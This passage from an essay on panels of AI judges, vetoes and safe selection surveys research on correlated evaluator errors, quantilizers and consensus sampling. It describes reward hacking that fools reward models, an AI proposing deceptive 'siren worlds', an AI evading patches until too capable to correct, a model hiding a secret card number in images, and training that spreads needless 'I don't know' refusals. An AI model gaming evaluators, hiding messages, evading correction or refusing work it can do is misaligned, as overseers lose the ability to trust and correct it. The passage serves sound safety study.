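Taking the correlations into account improved predictions of how panels would do on new items. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in loss, compared with 84% under independence. They also led to a different voting threshold in 41% of cases.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured joint failure directly. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors.

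The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

At the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391). Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. If this correlation came only from voting alike, the five-party calculation would give a false acceptance rate of about 12% under unanimity.

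Ambiguous sentence pairs, which people also disagree about, do not explain most of the problem. The panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison favors people, because an error that most annotators shared would count as the right answer.

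Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied false acceptance. They took true claims, changed a number or a name in each to make it false, and asked three small language models whether to accept the altered claims. Their main comparison used only false claims that a stronger model had correctly rejected, to exclude errors that were too hard to spot.

| Type of claim | False claims | All three accepted | Compared with independent errors |
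|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 214 | 15.9% | 3.13 times |
| Changed name | 286 | 3.1% | 18.13 times |

The multiple was largest for changed names, where the danger was smaller. The models seldom missed a changed name, so if their errors had been independent, there would have been almost no unanimous mistakes, and a few were enough to produce a high multiple.

When the same three models received a trusted reference text with each claim, they no longer unanimously accepted any of these false claims. The claims were easy to check because they directly contradicted the references. In a harder test with 190 false scientific claims, the number accepted unanimously fell from 10 to none, although the models' individual errors were still somewhat correlated.

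### Joint failure beyond pairs

A group of three or more parties cannot estimate its risk of a shared error just by measuring how often each pair errs together. Suppose three parties each err half the time. If their errors are independent, all three err together one time in eight. Now suppose that either exactly one party errs or all three do, and that the four possible patterns are equally likely. Each party still errs half the time, and the errors of any two are still independent, but all three err together one time in four. If instead either nobody errs or exactly two parties do, again with four equally likely patterns, the three never err together, even though every statistic about pairs is the same as in the other two cases.

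Chen (2026) states this general result in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and examines how much it matters in practice. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 language models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A common-factor model like Li and Hai's, fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models, predicts 2.1%. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.4. The gap was absent for two language models and widened as the group grew.

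Chen attributes the excess to problems that all the models fail, much like the occasions when the five parties vote alike. In the common-factor model, adding parties under unanimity eventually drives both false acceptance and the acceptance of good outcomes to zero. But if every party wrongly accepts certain outcomes, false acceptance levels off above zero, and further vetoes only block more good outcomes. Seventeen failures are a small sample for estimating that level, but a smaller test on programming problems showed the same pattern, with all 18 models failing 5 of 63 problems.

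Question format also affects how visible shared failures are. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the answer options, every model failed the same 10 questions. Lucky guesses can hide questions that no model can solve, and they are at least as likely in a yes-or-no vote on an outcome.

### From judging facts to judging values

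Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so they apply most directly to parties that misjudge consequences. If all three towns' systems relied on similar forecasts of the river and one failed to predict a flood, the others could easily miss it too.

Conclusions about errors in values are harder to draw, because there is no answer key for what a town values and the judges in the experiments were all trying to answer the same question. Parties that act for different people have reasons to score outcomes differently, so they may share fewer errors. But their designers may still have used the same training methods and overlooked the same things.

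Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer to testing values. They had AI judges choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with reference labels. On a general set of 400 pairs, three advanced models from different companies were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a dataset of human preferences about safety, the correlation was 0.60, so errors were no more independent when safety was at issue. But the labels in that dataset record what particular people preferred, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with those people.

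Verdicts alone also reveal little about the values behind them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) compared human and AI judgements on 500 ethical cases and the reasons given for them. Even when models reached the same verdict as most people, they weighed considerations such as harm, respect, justice and promises differently. Judges who agree on ordinary cases for different reasons could disagree on unusual ones, and a strong search tends to find unusual outcomes.

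There is also evidence that AI systems differ in their values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, put questions from moral psychology to models from most major providers. The models relied on different moral foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and these differences were larger in more capable models. Parties with such varied values might catch one another's omissions, but they could still all neglect the same thing.

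The evidence therefore supports treating agreement among similarly built parties as much weaker than their number suggests, but it is not enough to set a specific figure for values, such as two effective votes out of nine.

### Finding a shared error

For the polluted wells, evidence from outside the panel could be a water test, a limited trial of the schedule, or a report from a town that has already tried something similar. Zhou and Lin's reference texts likewise supplied facts that the judges had not produced themselves. Some harms appear only at full scale, so a limited trial would miss them.

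The parties also need to seek such evidence when they agree. Zhou and Lin compared different ways of deciding which claims to check against references. Without references, the panel's majority accepted 42.7% of false claims with changed numbers. Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed reduced this to 20.1%, and the judges had unanimously accepted all the false claims that remained. Checking every claim that the majority had accepted reduced it to zero and took about half as many checks as checking every claim.

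Outside evidence helps only with the errors it covers. When the false claims contradicted themselves, giving the judges a reference for every claim did not help them catch the faulty logic, and false acceptance rose from 1.3% to 13.8%. When a deliberately weak search tool supplied the references for scientific claims, the panel still accepted very few false claims, but its acceptance of true ones fell from 60% to about 30%.

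An outside source can also be wrong. Afrin and Shihab show that if a group measures its errors against a single noisy source, the noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two sources with independent errors solve this problem in theory, because only the judges' real errors show up against both. In practice, two outside models they used as sources agreed moderately on maths problems (a correlation of 0.42) but tended to disagree on open-ended questions (−0.21). Questions about values are more like the open-ended questions.

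The other safeguard is to include a party whose values have a different origin. Using systems from different companies is not enough. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined systems from different companies. A different design may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between two kinds of AI judge. Mixing abilities did better in tests by Hossain and colleagues, where adding five weaker models to six advanced ones raised the panel's value from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes.

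The five-party calculation gives an idea of what real independence is worth. Suppose the group adds a sixth party with the same pass rates as the others and still requires unanimity:

| Sixth party | Bad outcomes passed | Good outcomes passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 79.1% |
| Votes alike with the others 10% of the time | 3.1% | 75.7% |
| Always judges independently | 1.0% | 75.2% |

Both additions block about the same number of good outcomes, but only the independent party does much to stop bad ones. At the reservoir, the residents' veto could provide this independent check if someone told them about the wells.

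## Choosing among the outcomes that nobody vetoes

Catastrophe thresholds only remove catastrophic outcomes, so the parties need a second step to choose among the acceptable ones that remain. In vote by veto, the parties keep striking options until one is left, so no further step is needed.

That second step can undo much of the first. The table shows A's true score in the example with parties A, B and C, when the parties apply their vetoes and then choose among the survivors in one of four ways:

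| Second step | Default, P, Q | R added | R and S added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest Nash product | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest lowest score | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Random draw | 45 on average | 30 on average | 22.5 on average |

On the first menu, C's veto of Q protects A even when the outcome is chosen by maximizing the sum. But nobody vetoes R or S, so once they are available, A's mistakes do as much damage as they did without vetoes. Choosing at random has little appeal on menus this short. With R available, it gives A an average of 30, which the default would give A for certain. Random choice looks much better when a search produces thousands of candidates.

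### A small leak and a large search

Under unanimity, five independent parties with the pass rates used earlier let through 0.24% of bad outcomes. That is the rate for a single outcome. If a search turns up *N* bad candidates, the probability that at least one survives all five vetoes is

1 − (1 − 0.3⁵)^*N*.

This is 22% for 100 bad candidates and 91% for 1,000.

Suppose the search also finds as many good candidates as bad ones, and the bad candidates that survive the vetoes have the highest scores because large errors inflate them. A rule that picks the highest score then chooses a bad outcome whenever one survives. With a random draw from the survivors, the chance of a bad outcome is only 0.24 / (0.24 + 77.4), or about 0.3%.

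| Bad candidates, with as many good ones | Highest score picks a bad outcome | Random draw picks a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Searching through more candidates makes choosing the highest-scoring outcome that nobody vetoes riskier, but doesn't change the risk of drawing one at random. If the five parties vote alike 10% of the time, 3.2% of bad outcomes pass. With only 100 bad candidates, choosing the highest-scoring outcome then gives a bad one 96% of the time, compared with about 4% for a random draw.

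The table shows the worst case for the ranking. If errors have thin tails, the winner may be only moderately overrated, because Afrin and Shihab's bound on the overstatement grows only with the square root of log *K*. The random draw also has a weakness, because its result depends on where the candidates come from. If 99 out of 100 candidates are bad, about 24% of those that survive the vetoes are bad, so a random draw picks a bad one about 24% of the time.

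### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described the same danger in a search for good futures. Suppose people have confined a hostile AI so that it can only propose future worlds, each with an honest plan for bringing it about. People inspect each proposal, then approve or reject it. The AI will try to design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides enormous suffering where they won't find it. The AI has many places to hide the suffering because any inspection is far simpler than a whole world.

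The next step of the argument doesn't involve the AI. If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will come across them even if nobody designed them.

Truly good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, which need both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. Armstrong argued that marketing worlds would still crowd the top of the ranking. A *marketing world* may hide nothing terrible, but everything in it serves to impress the inspectors. He compared a world of happy people who live as they please with a world of puppets whose owner can make them do anything. The owner can make the puppets score higher on any scale an outside observer uses to measure happiness.

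Adding more checks changes which worlds rank highest, but the search then favours worlds that pass those checks too. This also applies to vetoes, because a veto is a check that an outcome has to pass.

Armstrong's remedy was to search less hard. People could set a bar, such as a world they would call really great, and pick at random from the worlds above it. He expected ordinary acceptable worlds to far outnumber siren and marketing worlds, because those have to meet very specific criteria. Taking the first acceptable world found would work similarly.

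Another option is to rank only a limited number of worlds. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no marketing world, but probably no good world either. Armstrong guessed that finding a good one might take a trillion random worlds. He preferred to let people name 25 yes-or-no decisions that they think will shape the future. These give 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures, which are much more likely than random worlds to include an acceptable one. The proposal fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that itself searches for worlds that impress inspectors.

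### When a lower bar helps

Commenters objected that lowering the threshold would not necessarily improve anything the inspection doesn't measure. The highest-scoring world is probably not the best by the true values, but it could still be better than a typical acceptable world. A lower threshold admits some worlds that are better by the true values and some that are worse. If the scores are the best estimate anyone has, the highest-scoring world is still the best bet.

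Armstrong replied that pursuing a very high score uses up resources that other things need. If people value apples but measure bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

Either side can be right, depending on the case. Suppose the towns have 100 units of water to divide between fields and wells, and their systems score only the water that reaches the fields. The highest-scoring schedule gives the wells nothing. Now suppose every schedule that gives the fields at least 60 units is acceptable, and these schedules are spread evenly. Choosing one at random leaves the wells 20 units on average. This helps, but if the wells need at least 30 units, they still fail in three draws out of four.

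Now suppose the overlooked harm is a pollutant that 5% of schedules release, regardless of their score. A randomly drawn schedule then has the same 5% risk as the top-scoring one, so the towns give up part of their harvest without reducing the risk.

The choice between a random draw and the top-ranked outcome therefore depends on whether errors get worse toward the top of the ranking, as they do in the extremal form of Goodhart's law but not in the regressional one. A random draw protects against the extremal form, but the parties give up the good outcomes that the ranking would have found.

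### Searches that stop just inside the line

When a veto rules out the highest-ranked option, a search can move on to the most similar option that remains. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. Once it is clever enough to consider giving people heroin, its programmers add a penalty of 100 points for doing so. The AI switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the banned list. After further patches, it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and later to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each patch works until the AI can think of more options. By the time it considers altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for the programmers to edit it against its will.

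Arbital lists three preconditions. The AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that a neighbour of the banned option can serve it too. There must be too many neighbouring options for anyone to describe them all. And the AI must lack an exact definition of what is valuable. In noughts and crosses, the second condition fails, because a player who may not use the centre has only eight other squares, and none of them is a close substitute for it. In chess, the third condition fails, because the rules define exactly what winning is.

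A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example from Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, a rule change blocked one of its strategies and it found a similar one. The post itself discusses whether an AI could learn from many example patches what people would want to forbid in general, and whether it might instead learn to manipulate people.

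A catastrophe threshold is harder to get around than a list of banned actions because it applies to consequences. C will veto any variant of Q that it scores below 20, however the proposer describes it. But a search can still settle on a variant that C scores at exactly 20. If the parties scored a redesigned Q at 97, 74 and 20, it would escape C's veto and beat P by 191 to 180. Q would also escape the veto after a side payment from A.

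Maximizing the sum within the acceptable set will often push a party down to its threshold if that party's interests conflict with a higher total. A threshold therefore has to be a score that the party can live with. If C's designers set the threshold at 20 but C's people cannot bear anything below 35, the search is likely to find outcomes that give C a score between 20 and 35.

Arbital recommends that an AI use a whitelist, choosing only among kinds of strategy that people have actively approved, because a list of exclusions will always have gaps. The towns could do this by considering only types of schedule they have run before, but they would then miss any good schedule of a new type.

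The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that a design that maximizes a simple goal and adds ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed" to him. He expected sensible developers not to build one, so he was less worried about this problem. A reply suggested that the real disagreement was whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over such a rich set of options.

### Drawing from the top of the range

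A random draw from the whole acceptable set ignores which outcomes score better. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), proposed a compromise between random choice and maximizing, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution *γ* over actions, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their probabilities under *γ*. At *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks it comes closer to a maximizer.

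The point of this design is a limit on harm that holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Restricting the draw to the top fraction *q* can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm from action *a*, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × (expected harm of a draw from *γ*).

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% is therefore at most ten times as harmful as the base distribution, and one that uses the top 1% is at most a hundred times as harmful. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

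In the earlier search, with 1,000 good and 1,000 bad candidates, about 774 good ones and 2.4 bad ones survive the five vetoes on average. We again assume that the bad ones rank first.

| Choice among the survivors | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Random draw from all | 0.3% |
| Random draw from the top 10% | 3% |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 31% |
| Highest score | 91% |

The towns could use the top 10% if they thought the better schedules there were worth a tenfold increase in risk. Unlike the random draw, this option lets them decide how much to trust their scores.

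According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the optimality theorem is the important part of Taylor's work. The theorem applies when a safe policy is easy to specify but the possible harm is hard to describe, except that it is never negative. The commenter adds that developers already penalize language models during training for drifting away from a trusted starting point.

Quantilizers also answer an objection to AI systems that settle for any good enough result. The objection is that such a system might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would get a good enough result. A quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is rare enough under *γ*.

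The choice of *γ* matters a lot, because few schedules that engineers have drafted over the decades will flood the hatchery, but many drafted by an AI system that shares A's mistake may. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games. Repetition weakens the guarantee because the factors multiply. If a disaster takes three particular choices in a row, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% each time can make it up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

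### Training against several evaluators

AI developers have met the same problem when training language models. They often score a language model's answers with a *reward model*, a learned model of human preferences. The language model can then learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. A common defence is to combine the scores of several reward models.

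Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine reward models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for the true values, and in some tests the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training data.

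The first tests used *best-of-n sampling*, which draws *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score. This makes a bad answer at most *n* times as likely as in a single draw, but that is a loose limit in these tests, where *n* went up to 12,500. As *n* grew, the true score never fell with the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall with the average when the labels were noisy. Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model toward higher scores. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

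Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used preference data from people and varied how much the reward models in an ensemble had in common. In some ensembles, the models shared their initial training and differed only in the last stage, while in others they differed from the start. On a summarization task, with the largest reward models they trained for ensembles, answers chosen by a typical single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. Ensembles with shared initial training raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles that differed from the start raised it to 90%. Overall, taking the lowest score worked less well than the alternatives.

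Eisenstein and colleagues also found five reward hacks that even the more varied ensembles did not prevent, because all the members rewarded them. A model trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. One summarization model doubled the length of its summaries and copied more of the source text. Another, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the chances for error. The researchers suggest that reward models disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake about answers unlike any in their training data. Optimization tends to move toward such answers.

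These models were small by current standards, but the pattern has persisted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school maths problems without giving it the correct answers. Its reward was the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether each answer was correct. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when it was trained with the correct answers. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

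Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators, the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way because the model found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators endorsed. This happened even though the rule for combining their verdicts was fairly cautious. The rule averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, which amounts to multiplying them, as the Nash product multiplies gains, so an evaluator that gave an answer a very low probability of being correct could nearly veto it.

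Outside evidence did help. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% largely prevented the collapse. The parties at the reservoir might benefit similarly from thoroughly checking a few randomly chosen schedules, provided that whoever proposes schedules cannot tell which ones they will check.

Evaluators can also share a mistaken objection, and training can then spread it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", and AI judges provided the reward. One strict judge rejected 11 of a model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former capitals it had known, though none of those questions had appeared in training. When the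 researchers blocked the words "I don't know", 94% of the answers it had withheld were right, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges had the same doubt. The two models in the study still lost 85% and 95% of these capitals, and the loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. Mistakes about single answers, by contrast, barely spread to new questions. If the same holds for values, an evaluator that misjudges a whole type of schedule can make the trained system avoid that type altogether, while misjudging one schedule does limited damage in training.

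### Consensus sampling

The methods so far all start from scores, but *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from probabilities. Its method uses several AI models, each of which can generate outputs and compute the probability that it would generate any given output. The method returns an output only if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it.

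The user sets two numbers in advance, the number *s* of models whose safety the guarantee relies on, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. With *k* models, each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and let it generate an output *y*.
2. Ask every model for its probability of generating *y*, and sort the *k* probabilities from lowest to highest.
3. Accept *y* with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest values divided by the average of all *k*.
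4. If *y* is rejected, start another round. After *R* rejections, abstain.

The chance that step 1 produces *y* equals the average of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this average, so the chance that a round returns *y* is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities. Making one model generate a particular output every time does not raise the *s* lowest probabilities if the other models rarely produce that output.

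This gives a limit on risk. For any set of unsafe outputs,

risk ≤ *R* × (average risk of the *s* safest models).

If each of those models produces an unsafe output once in a million times, the risk after ten rounds is at most ten in a million. This bound holds even if nobody knows which models are safe or how to recognize an unsafe output. The factor *R* limits how much the risk can increase, as 1/*q* does for a quantilizer and *n* does for best-of-*n* sampling, but here the increase is measured relative to the safest models.

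The price is abstention. Let *Z* be the chance that a single round returns something, which is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, added up over all outputs. The method then abstains with probability

(1 − *Z*)^*R*.

More rounds reduce abstentions but weaken the limit on risk. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other method achieves a better worst-case trade-off between the two.

### Three models and one bad output

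Suppose two models each produce the safe outputs X and Y half of the time, and a third always produces the unsafe output U. With *s* = 2, the calculation is:

| Output | Three probabilities, sorted | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 75% |
| Y | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 75% |
| U | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |

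A round never returns U. It returns X a quarter of the time and Y a quarter of the time, so it yields an answer half the time. After four rounds, the chance of having no answer is about 6%.

Setting *s* = 1 gives every model a veto. The third model never produces X or Y, and the other two never produce U, so the lowest probability is zero for all three outputs and the method always abstains. With *s* = 3, the method accepts every output, and U appears a third of the time.

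If two of the three models always produce U, the sorted probabilities are 0, 0 and 0.5 for both X and Y, and 0, 1 and 1 for U. With *s* = 2, the method can now return only U. This is consistent with the guarantee, since the two safest models now include an unsafe one.

Consensus sampling is therefore well suited to catching mistakes that only a minority of the models make. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a hidden flaw that someone has planted in one model than against tricks that fool most current models. In the reservoir example, it can stop an error like A's if B's and C's systems would seldom propose the outcome that A's system proposes, but it returns S if all the systems often propose S.

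The safe models' outputs also have to overlap. If one safe model always produces X and the other always produces Y, each output is supported by only one model, so with *s* = 2 the method always abstains. Kalai and colleagues show that with three models, *s* = 2 and an overlap of at least 20% between the two safe ones, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9^*R*, which is still 35% after ten rounds. Long texts are worse because two good models will seldom write the same page, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The method is more promising for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers.

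Consensus sampling has a further difficulty when parties have different values, because how often a system would propose an outcome doesn't show whether the people it represents could live with it. For example, B's system might never propose P because it always proposes something that suits B slightly better. Consensus sampling would count this as a lack of support for P, although B has no objection to it.

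### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues chose an example in which the danger is a secret message that a model hides in an ordinary-looking image. Some methods of hiding the message are undetectable by any efficient inspection of the image. The model's probabilities can still reveal that a message is hidden, because that model was much more likely than the others to generate that particular image.

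In a test with 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each of its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of those images. Picking a source at random would therefore be unsafe a third of the time. Consensus sampling with *s* = 2 never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

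Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 12%. This adversary was also easy to catch because it put all of its probability on its own image, as the third model puts all of its on U. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check.

They also limit any secret message leaked through the method to log₂(*R* + 1) bits per answer. With three rounds, the limit is 2 bits, whereas the card number took 67. But leaks can add up over repeated use, so an adversary with enough answers could still extract the whole number.

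### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for letting unsafe models interfere. An unsafe model can make safe outputs less likely to be accepted by giving them a very low probability, as the third model in the example does. If it produced X and Y each half of the time, like the others, every round would yield an answer.

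The proposed alternative, *reliable consensus sampling*, runs the same rounds but keeps a record of the rejected outputs. If all *R* rounds fail, it enters a "trace phase". It takes up to *s* rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities and, for each one, adds up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities that the models gave it. It then returns the output with the largest total, so it always gives an answer.

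The limit on its risk has an extra term:

risk ≤ *R* × (average risk of the *s* safest models) + (1 − *Z*)^*R* × *ρ*,

where *ρ* is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The extra term shrinks quickly as *R* grows, provided that the safe models overlap enough. The experiments in the paper found higher safety and usefulness than with the original method, at a similar speed.

With few rounds, though, the extra term can be large. In the example with X, Y and U, a single round fails half the time, and in two thirds of those failures the rejected output is U. The trace phase must then return U, so U is the result a third of the time, as often as if someone had picked a model at random. With two rounds, U is the result 22% of the time. If the two rejected outputs are X and U, the trace phase returns U, because U's highest probability is 1 and X's is 0.5. The original method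 never returns U with one round or two. With ten rounds, the trace phase almost never returns U, because all ten rounds fail less than 0.1% of the time.

The paper adds a feedback step for repeated use. If someone later finds that an output was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. This could remove the third model after its first success, but only once someone notices the harm, which may be too late if the harm is catastrophic.

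Which version is better depends on the default. Abstaining at the reservoir would mean keeping last year's schedule, which is a reasonable tradeoff for never returning U. But if last year's schedule would leave a town without water, abstaining would itself be a catastrophe, and the parties might prefer a method that always produces an answer, if they can run enough rounds.

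## Blocked improvements, deadlock and strategic refusal

Suppose P would give everyone 60, but C scores it at 15 because its designers made a mistake. C's threshold is 20, so it vetoes P as well as Q. If the menu contains only the default, P and Q, all three parties get 30 instead of 60. C loses as much as the others, even though by its own scores the veto prevented a catastrophe.

Under a veto rule, one party's underestimate is enough to block an outcome, but summing the scores would have selected P over the default despite this error. With only those two options on the menu, P would still win by 135 to 90, and it would win even if C scored it at 0.

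Vetoing a good outcome can also lead the parties to select a bad one. When R is available and the parties pick the acceptable outcome whose lowest score across the parties is highest, they normally get P. If C wrongly vetoes P, the same rule selects R, and A's true score falls from 60 to 0. Neither C's error about P nor A's error about R would have reduced A's score to 0 on its own.

### Weighing protection against the cost of agreeing

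Buchanan and Tullock compare voting rules by two costs that a person can expect from them. Both depend on *k*, the number of people out of *N* who must agree to a decision. *External costs*, *E*(*k*), are what the person expects to suffer from decisions that others take against their interests. They fall as *k* rises and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody will knowingly let others harm them when they can prevent it. *Decision costs*, *D*(*k*), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they climb steeply near unanimity. The best rule for that person has the *k* that minimizes

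*E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*).

Here are some made-up numbers for five parties and two kinds of decision:

| Approvals required | Decision costs | External costs, ordinary decision | Total | External costs, ruinous decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 200 | 201 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 30 | 190 | 192 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 22 | 170 | 174 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 120 | 128 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

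The best number of approvals is four for the ordinary decision and five for the ruinous one. Buchanan and Tullock expect the second pattern, in which external costs stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, when a decision could take away someone's property rights. Without something close to a veto, a person may prefer that the matter not be decided collectively at all.

Decision costs in this model include the value of bargains that people never make, so they include the 90 points that the parties lose when C blocks P. Buchanan and Tullock think these losses could make the cost of unanimity approach infinity in large groups, although small groups may be able to agree unanimously without high decision costs.

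Specification errors also weaken the other half of the argument, because unanimity eliminates external costs only if each party recognizes the decisions that would harm it. In this case, A fails to recognize that R would harm it.

### Whose default?

Rae objected in 1975 that a right of consent cannot free anyone from the authority of others, because it is logically impossible for everyone to have such a right. When one party blocks a change, the default stays in force for everyone, including those who never agreed to it. A single party can keep a default it likes by using its veto, but changing the default requires everyone's agreement.

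For example, suppose last year's water schedule is worth 70 to the fishing town and 20 to each of the other two, and a new schedule is worth 60 to each town. If every change needs unanimous consent, the fishing town can block the new schedule and keep the others at 20. If the new schedule had been in force first, the other towns could have refused to switch to the old one. The outcome depends on which schedule is in force first, even though the towns' values and the voting rule are the same in both cases.

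A catastrophe threshold reduces this problem. The fishing town scores the new schedule at 60, so with a threshold of 20 it would let the schedule pass if it were honest. The objection still applies in full when the default is itself a catastrophe for someone.

A veto therefore protects a party only as well as the default does. Suppose a drought makes the default, last year's schedule, worth 5 to C. If C vetoes Q, which it scores at 10, and the parties then fail to agree on anything else, C gets 5 and would have done better to accept Q. Before vetoing an outcome, a party needs to consider both how bad it is and what is likely to replace it.

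Defaults can also get worse during the talks. If last year's schedule loses a point a week as the reservoir silts up, a default of 30 falls below the threshold after eleven weeks. The party that suffers least from the delay can then wait for the others to give in. The towns could agree in advance on a fallback that everyone can tolerate, but they would also need a default in case they couldn't agree on that fallback.

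### Refusing for gain

C might also lie. Suppose it scores P at 60 but announces a score of 15, and the parties can transfer points one for one. C offers to drop its objection if A and B give it 25 points each. A and B would each still have 35, which is better than the default, and C would have 110. A and B cannot easily tell this refusal from an honest one, or from a mistake.

Buchanan and Tullock explain the incentive in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. An agreement that benefits everyone creates a surplus to divide, and each party can get more of it by hiding how much it stands to gain. P is worth a combined 90 points more than the default to the three parties. If each insists on a gain of 40, their demands total 120 and the talks fail, although each could have gained 30.

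When consent is bought from one party at a time, the last to agree can get the most. Suppose a water company would earn 90 from a new schedule and has to buy the consent of the three towns one by one. If it pays the first two 20 each and cannot get that money back, it would then pay the third almost 90 rather than abandon the project. Every town therefore wants to be third, and the project may never start. Buchanan and Tullock write that under unanimity, voters' rewards would be proportionate to their "stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness".

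A false veto can be worthwhile even if no payments are possible. If R is an option and the parties choose the acceptable outcome with the highest sum, they choose R. C slightly prefers P, by 60 to 55, so it could claim that R is catastrophic and get P instead. C's lie would save A from its own mistake, but A believes it is losing 40 points and could retaliate by calling P catastrophic. If neither backs down, everyone gets the default.

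One way to reduce strategic refusal, according to Buchanan and Tullock, is to make each party replaceable. Some American towns let owners of 20% of the property near a site block an exception to the zoning rules. A developer then needs the consent of only about 80% of the owners and can look elsewhere if one of them asks too much. For the same reason, it is easier to win over any 51 people out of 100 than to get unanimous agreement from a group of 51. But a party that is the only one harmed then loses its veto.

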